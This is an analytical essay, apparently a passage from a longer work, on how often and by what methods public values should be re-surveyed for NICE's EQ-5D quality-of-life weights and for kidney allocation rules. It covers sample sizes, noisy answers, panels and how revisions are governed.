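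Replacing them was slow. A more detailed version of the questionnaire came out in 2009, with five possible answers per question instead of three. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2018) provided values for it, based on 996 people in England. Independent reviewers then criticised the quality of some interviews and how the analysis treated illogical answers, and NICE told companies in its *Position statement* to keep using the old values. Sampson (2021), in *NICE and the EQ-5D-5L*, called the debate "protracted and misguided". In October 2019 NICE announced a new study and expected the data and analysis by mid-2021. The interviews took place in 2023, and NICE adopted the results on 27 August 2026.

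It is hard to say whether NICE was right to refuse the 2018 values, because no outside standard exists for judging which value set is more accurate. Cheng and colleagues scored the same 7,169 people with both newer sets, and the averages were nearly identical, at 0.885 with the 2018 values and 0.891 with the new ones. The gap was wider among people who described their own health as very bad, the group that most needs treatment, whose averages were 0.313 with the 2018 values and 0.243 with the new ones.

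### What the new values changed

*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) draws on interviews with 1,200 people across the UK's four nations. Anxiety or depression and usual activities count for more than they did in the old values. Mobility and self-care count for relatively less, and pain remains the biggest concern, according to OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*. People also seem less willing to give up years of life to avoid poor health.

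That last change affects which treatments look worth their price. The figures below are invented but follow the pattern Biz and colleagues found, in which values rise, most of all for the worst states. Each treatment costs £18,000 and its effect lasts two years.

| | Old values | New values |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year in poor health | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Value of a year in better health | 0.80 | 0.82 |
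| Treatment 1 adds two years in poor health: gain | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Treatment 1: cost per quality-adjusted life year | £18,000 | £15,000 |
| Treatment 2 turns two years of poor health into better health: gain | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Treatment 2: cost per quality-adjusted life year | £30,000 | £40,900 |

NICE's usual limit is now £25,000 to £35,000, so Treatment 2 would go from affordable to too expensive, although it works as well as before.

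Biz and colleagues re-ran 39 past NICE decisions with the new values. For cancer drugs, the cost per quality-adjusted life year fell by a median of 12%. For treatments that improved life without lengthening it, such as those for migraine and eczema, it rose by a median of 59%. The second figure comes from only 11 results, and NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) cautions that it is uncertain. The gains from most of these treatments were also very small, so a modest price cut could offset much of the rise.

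Nobody can say how much of this reflects a change in the public's values, because the questionnaire, the interview method and the statistical model all changed between the two surveys. NICE acknowledges this in *The EQ-5D-5L*, its guide to the change. The researchers could have estimated how far opinion had moved by also asking a second sample some of the old questions in the old way.

### Reasons to ask again

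Studies in other countries give better evidence that values change. *Time-Specific Differences in Stated Preferences for Health in the United States* (2022) compares surveys from 2002 and 2017 that used the same method for all health states people considered better than being dead. The 2017 values were 0.05 higher on average after adjustment for differences in who took part, so Americans had become less willing to trade length of life for quality, as the British apparently have. The surveys used different methods for states considered worse than being dead, and the size of the change depended on how the researchers converted one scale to the other.

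*Is There a Shelf Life for EQ-5D Value Sets* (2026) reports on surveys about a decade apart in China and Singapore. In the earlier surveys, the problem that most lowered the value people gave to a health state was poor mobility in China and anxiety or depression in Singapore. In the later surveys, it was pain in both countries. Better interviewing technology may explain part of the difference.

Changes in a population's mix of ages and sexes also seem to affect value sets less than one would expect. Jonker reweighted the original British, Japanese and American answers to match each country's mix in 2022, and no component of any value set moved by more than 0.01. The calculation assumes that a 30-year-old today thinks like a 30-year-old in the 1990s, so it tests the effect of an ageing population but not whether opinions have changed.

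These surveys asked people about their own health, whereas a survey for organ allocation asks which of two strangers should come first. OHE points out that the two kinds of question can produce conflicting answers. The new British values favour treatments that extend life, yet when researchers ask how the health service should treat people near the end of life, many respondents would rather improve quality of life. The EQ-5D studies make it plausible that views about kidney patients also shift over a decade or two, but they can't show in which direction or how far.

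The weights on a kidney list could also need revising even when nobody's principles have changed. Suppose a wearable dialysis machine let patients work and travel normally. A six-year wait would then be much less of a burden, and people who had given waiting a high weight because dialysis is miserable would have reason to lower that weight. New facts can have the same effect. Some participants in the American kidney consultation gave weight to long waits because they expected those patients to die soon, and they might answer differently if hospital records showed otherwise.

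There is also a case for asking again when no change in values has been measured. When NICE gave up the 1993 values, nobody under about 50 had been an adult at the time of the survey. If the reason to follow a rule is that the public chose it, that reason weakens as the people who chose it become a minority, even if a new survey would have produced the same numbers.

### Reasons not to ask too often

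Patients make plans around allocation rules. A British patient who has waited six years might reasonably decline a poor-quality kidney because the top tier is only a year away. If the threshold then moved to nine years because of a new survey, that decision would turn out badly through no fault of the patient's. The problem is worse for living donors, who get priority under American policy if they later need an organ. Anyone who gave a kidney partly on that understanding can fairly object if the public later thinks past donors deserve less.

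One response is to let existing patients keep the old weights. NICE planned something similar for treatments. It would apply the new values only to evaluations that start after the change and would not reopen old decisions because of the change alone. A migraine drug that NICE approved in 2025 therefore keeps its approval, while a similar drug could fail on the same evidence in 2027. This is somewhat unfair but workable, because NICE judges each treatment separately.

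It would not work on a waiting list, where patients compete directly. In the running example, Patient B has waited four years longer than Patient A. Suppose each year of waiting now earns two points instead of three.

| | Patient A | Patient B | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights for both | 26 | 28 | B |
| New weights for both | 24 | 22 | A |
| Old weights for B, who joined first | 24 | 28 | B |

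In the last row, B's years of waiting count for more than A's only because B joined the list before the change. Anyone who joined earlier would keep that advantage for years, so the new values would take effect very slowly. It seems better to move everyone to the new weights on one date, announced well in advance, and to make exceptions only for real promises such as the one to living donors.

Frequent surveys can also make opinions seem to have changed when they haven't. Suppose a health service repeats a survey about 28 pairs of patients and tests for a change in opinion on each pair at the usual 5% level. If no opinions have changed and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one pair will show a significant change is 76% (1 − 0.95²⁸). A committee that acted on every significant result would then revise the rule after most surveys, even though opinions had stayed the same.

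The cost of paying respondents is a weaker objection. Keswani and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour for sessions of about 22 minutes, so paying 2,700 people at that rate would cost roughly $12,000. Careful interviews and independent checks cost far more, and the time required may be a greater burden than the money. NICE took almost seven years to go from announcing its new study to using the results.

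Every revision is also an occasion for lobbying, because somebody gains from it. After NICE adopted the new values, Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reported the view of the British drug industry's trade association. The association had run its own test on 71 past appraisals. It warned that patients could lose access to some medicines and asked for additional measures if they did. Bruce (2025), in *UK-US Trade Deal*, discussed the new values and drug prices in the context of a trade agreement. The deal can't have influenced the public's answers, which researchers had collected two years earlier. But officials have some power over the result when they choose when to ask the public or when to start using the answers, so companies have good reason to lobby them.

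### Fixed dates or triggers?

A fixed schedule reduces that power. If the law requires a survey every five years, nobody can postpone it to avoid inconvenient answers, or bring it forward while a scandal is in the news. Patients also know when the rules might change. But the timing of a scheduled survey doesn't depend on events. A survey due in April 2020 would have recorded the public's priorities during a lockdown, and if a new treatment arrived a month after a survey, the public wouldn't be asked about it for nearly five years.

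A trigger starts a survey when something relevant happens, such as a new therapy, a change in the law or a drop in how often the rule matches fresh judgments. This puts effort where it is most useful, but someone has to notice the trigger and be willing to act on it. The EQ-5D had no fixed renewal date, and the new 2009 questionnaire that prompted its revision took 17 years to have its full effect in England.

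NICE now has a process that falls in between. At a fixed time each year, it opens a two-month window in which anyone with an interest can propose changes to its methods, for any reason. The weakness is that companies and large charities are much better at writing proposals than, say, former heavy drinkers who need a liver.

For organ allocation, it would be sensible to run a small survey every year or two and a full one at least every five years or so. The small survey would repeat a few of the trade-offs that matter most to the ranking, such as waiting time against survival. If the answers on any of these shifted by more than a preset amount, and a second sample confirmed the shift, the full survey would start early. In the example of 28 pairs, requiring confirmation at the same 5% level would cut the chance of a false alarm from 76% to about 7%.

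The five-year interval is a judgment, since Jonker notes that value sets have no accepted expiry date. The Asian studies found differences after about ten years, which suggests that ten years is too long to go without checking. Because a new elicitation also takes time to prepare, a health service that starts planning only when the old weights have clearly failed may have to use them for several more years.

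### How many people to ask

Inconsistent answers make real changes harder to detect. The following illustration uses invented figures. Suppose 60% of the public favours the patient who has waited longer, and a few years later only 55% does. Suppose also that 12% of answers are random flips, in which a person picks the opposite of what they really favour. That is close to the rate that Boerstler and colleagues found for pairs that divided people. The first survey would record

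0.88 × 60% + 0.12 × 40% = 57.6%

and the second would record 53.8%. A real fall of 5 points looks like one of 3.8.

The number of people needed in each survey depends on the size of the gap. If p₁ and p₂ are the two recorded shares, the standard formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of this size if it has happened.

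| Answers flipped | 60% appears as | 55% appears as | People needed per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 55.0% | about 1,500 |
| 12% | 57.6% | 53.8% | about 2,700 |
| 20% | 56.0% | 53.0% | about 4,300 |

The existing kidney surveys are far too small to detect modest changes in people's judgments. With 12% of answers flipped, repeating Freedman's survey with another 289 people would reliably detect only shifts of about 15 percentage points or more on any one pair.

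The amount of noise can also differ between surveys. If the second questionnaire were more tiring and flips rose from 12% to 20%, support that had stayed at 60% would seem to fall from 57.6% to 56%. The remedy is to repeat some questions within each session, as both kidney studies did. When each answer has a 12% chance of being a flip, two answers to the same question will differ 21% of the time (2 × 0.12 × 0.88). Researchers who see 21% disagreement can work backwards to the 12% and correct for it:

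true share = (recorded share − 0.12) / (1 − 2 × 0.12)

This correction turns a recorded 57.6% into 60%. It removes the distortion, but more people are still needed, and it fails if one side of the debate is less consistent than the other.

### Whom to ask, and what

Asking the same people again, as a panel, requires fewer participants than drawing a new sample because each person serves as their own comparison. If the fall from 60% to 55% came from 5% of people changing their minds and nobody moving the other way, about 1,300 panel members would be enough to detect it, compared with 2,700 people in each of two separate samples. If 15% had moved one way and 10% the other, the panel would need about 1,900 members.

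A panel can also distinguish changed minds from inconsistent answering. Suppose members contradict themselves on 21% of repeated questions within a session. If their answers a year apart also differ 21% of the time, there is no sign that individuals have changed their minds. If they differ 30% of the time, momentary inconsistency does not fully explain the difference. The 21% figure could be too low, though, because people may remember a question they saw ten minutes earlier.

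When researchers survey the same panel repeatedly, its members grow older and get used to the task, and the less patient ones drop out. Keswani and colleagues lost most of their participants within two weeks. A fresh sample in each round shows what the current public thinks, including people who were children in the last round. Researchers who use both methods can compare the results. If the panel's answers change between rounds but the fresh samples' answers don't, taking part in the survey is the likely cause.

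Some questions should stay word for word the same in every round, because otherwise the effect of new wording will look like a change in opinion. If researchers find better questions, they can add them alongside the originals. The survey should also always ask respondents who should come first, which is the information the rule requires, and not what they would want for themselves.

Choices alone don't reveal why people changed their minds, so Keswani and colleagues suggest also asking people for the concepts behind their decisions, or for their views on the system's goals. Reasons are most useful after people's judgments have shifted. For example, if support for counting waiting time falls because people have heard that dialysis has improved, a committee can check whether it has. Asking for reasons at the end of a session is safer, since explaining one choice can alter the next.

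The new EQ-5D study let participants mark valuations they would reconsider, and the researchers excluded those. This simple form of reflection removes some mistakes. In a survey about kidney patients, it would be better to let people change their answers, because the choices they want to reconsider are probably the close ones, which provide the most information about the weights.

A stronger form would invite a random part of the sample to spend a day with clinicians and patients, then answer again. Comparing their answers with everyone else's would show how information and discussion change people's answers. How much weight each set deserves depends on why they differ. The organisers should publish both, because whoever chooses the clinicians and patients can influence the outcome.

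### What to do with the old answers

Engineers have to decide how to combine new answers with old ones. Keswani and colleagues mention several methods, each based on a different assumption about why people change.

Son and colleagues give recent choices more weight. Suppose surveys in 2022, 2024 and 2026 find 60%, 60% and 50% support for the patient who has waited longer, and each survey counts half as much as the next. The weights are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the combined figure is 54.3%, compared with a plain average of 56.7%. This is reasonable if opinion is really changing, but if the fall in 2026 was a reaction to one news story, the method gives that reaction more weight than a plain average would.

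A method by Chowdhury and colleagues tolerates noisy answers. Methods of this kind assume that some answers are errors and keep the model from fitting them, but a sincere minority view can look just like noise. If 12% of people believe that past drinking should never count against a patient, a model built on the assumption that 12% of answers are mistakes may learn to ignore their view. Repeating questions also helps here, because people with a conviction give the same unusual answer twice.

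Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue for updating a system's objectives while it is in use, because designers rarely manage to write down everything people care about. The British liver score, for example, left out quality of life, and patients noticed. But the method depends on someone seeing and reporting the system's mistakes, and most patients who lose an organ to someone else never find out. Continuous updating could also give two patients with identical facts different scores in the same month. It would be better to collect complaints and suggestions continuously and change the weights only on published dates.

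Other methods treat people as still learning what they prefer and aim for the view they will eventually reach. These methods suit someone new to kidney allocation. They assume that the person will reach a settled view, which may not be true of everyone, since some participants' weights kept shifting through all five sessions.

### Choosing the next question

Choosing each survey question based on earlier answers, which computer scientists call active learning, can also save effort. Johnston, Vossler and colleagues (2023) used a method of this kind to learn how Mechanical Turk workers would prioritise COVID-19 patients.

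Each question halves the range of possible answers, as in a number-guessing game. Suppose a year of waiting is worth between 0 and 8 predicted years of life to a respondent. The first question offers a trade at 4 years. If the respondent thinks a year of waiting is worth less than that, the next question offers 2, and so on. Four questions narrow the answer to a range of half a year. A fixed list would need 15 questions, one at every half-year, for the same precision.

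The savings depend on reliable answers. If each answer has a 12% chance of being flipped, the chance that all four are right is only 60% (0.88⁴), and an early error permanently confines the search to the wrong half of the range. The real risk is probably greater, because the questions move towards the point where the respondent is undecided, and people contradict themselves most there. A more cautious method would ask some questions twice and take longer to rule out unlikely values.

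Active learning also assumes that the order of questions doesn't affect the answers, although it gives each respondent a different order. It further assumes that the designer has picked the right kind of model. For example, an algorithm that searches for the best weight per child will never detect that a respondent cares only whether there are any children, because it won't select the question that would show this.

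Adaptive questions also make it harder to compare results when values are elicited again. If an algorithm chooses different questions in 2026 and 2031, a difference in the results could come from the questions rather than from changed values. Adaptive questions should therefore supplement the fixed ones. They could help most with patients and clinicians, who are hard to recruit and have little time.

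### Testing and adopting a revision

Before a health service adopts new weights, it should run them on past cases, as NICE did with its 39 decisions. An organ allocation service could replay several years of offers and publish who would have moved up or down, by age, sex, blood group, region and illness. This would reveal side effects that no respondent considered. Freedman's scores, for example, mainly affected patients who were hard to match.

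New values may disadvantage some patients. NICE found that people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis were among those who could lose from the new values, and that these conditions could count as disabilities under British equality law. It still proposed the change because it considered the new values more accurate for everyone, and it promised to train its committees to recognise the affected groups and use the flexibility its methods allow. That is defensible if the new values are more accurate. It is less convincing when part of the change comes from the method of measurement, because those patients would then lose out without the public having decided that their quality of life matters less.

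The new EQ-5D study is a good example of how to check the survey itself. An independent team reviewed the plan before the interviews began, inspected the data at set points and tested whether the modelling could be reproduced. The researchers also chose among statistical models using criteria they had set in advance. Such checks would have been even more useful in the earlier study, where the serious criticism came after publication and the argument over it lasted for years.

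NICE made the final decision on the new British values after a four-week public consultation. It had said that academic experts would make the main choices of method, with advice from NICE, the health department and NHS England. The foundation that develops and licenses the questionnaire paid for the work. The government kept more control over the amount that NICE may pay for a quality-adjusted life year, and NICE (2025) told its board that ministers would seek the power to direct it. This division makes some sense, because a government that raises taxes should decide how much to spend but should not be able to adjust the public's answers about what makes life worth living.

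An organ allocation service could divide the work in a similar way. Researchers with no stake in the result would run the survey, and the public body responsible for the rule would decide whether to adopt the new weights, within legal limits on discrimination. That body should be free to refuse, since a survey can be badly done or its results unjust. But it should have to say in advance what would justify a refusal, and publicly explain any refusal it makes.

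The rules also need to cover what happens if nobody makes a decision. The 1993 values stayed in force for so long partly because keeping them required no decision. Approval of the weights could instead expire on a set date, but a waiting list can't stop while a committee decides, so the old weights would have to stay in use in the meantime. The rules could at least require the service to tell patients that the approval had lapsed and who was responsible for renewing it.
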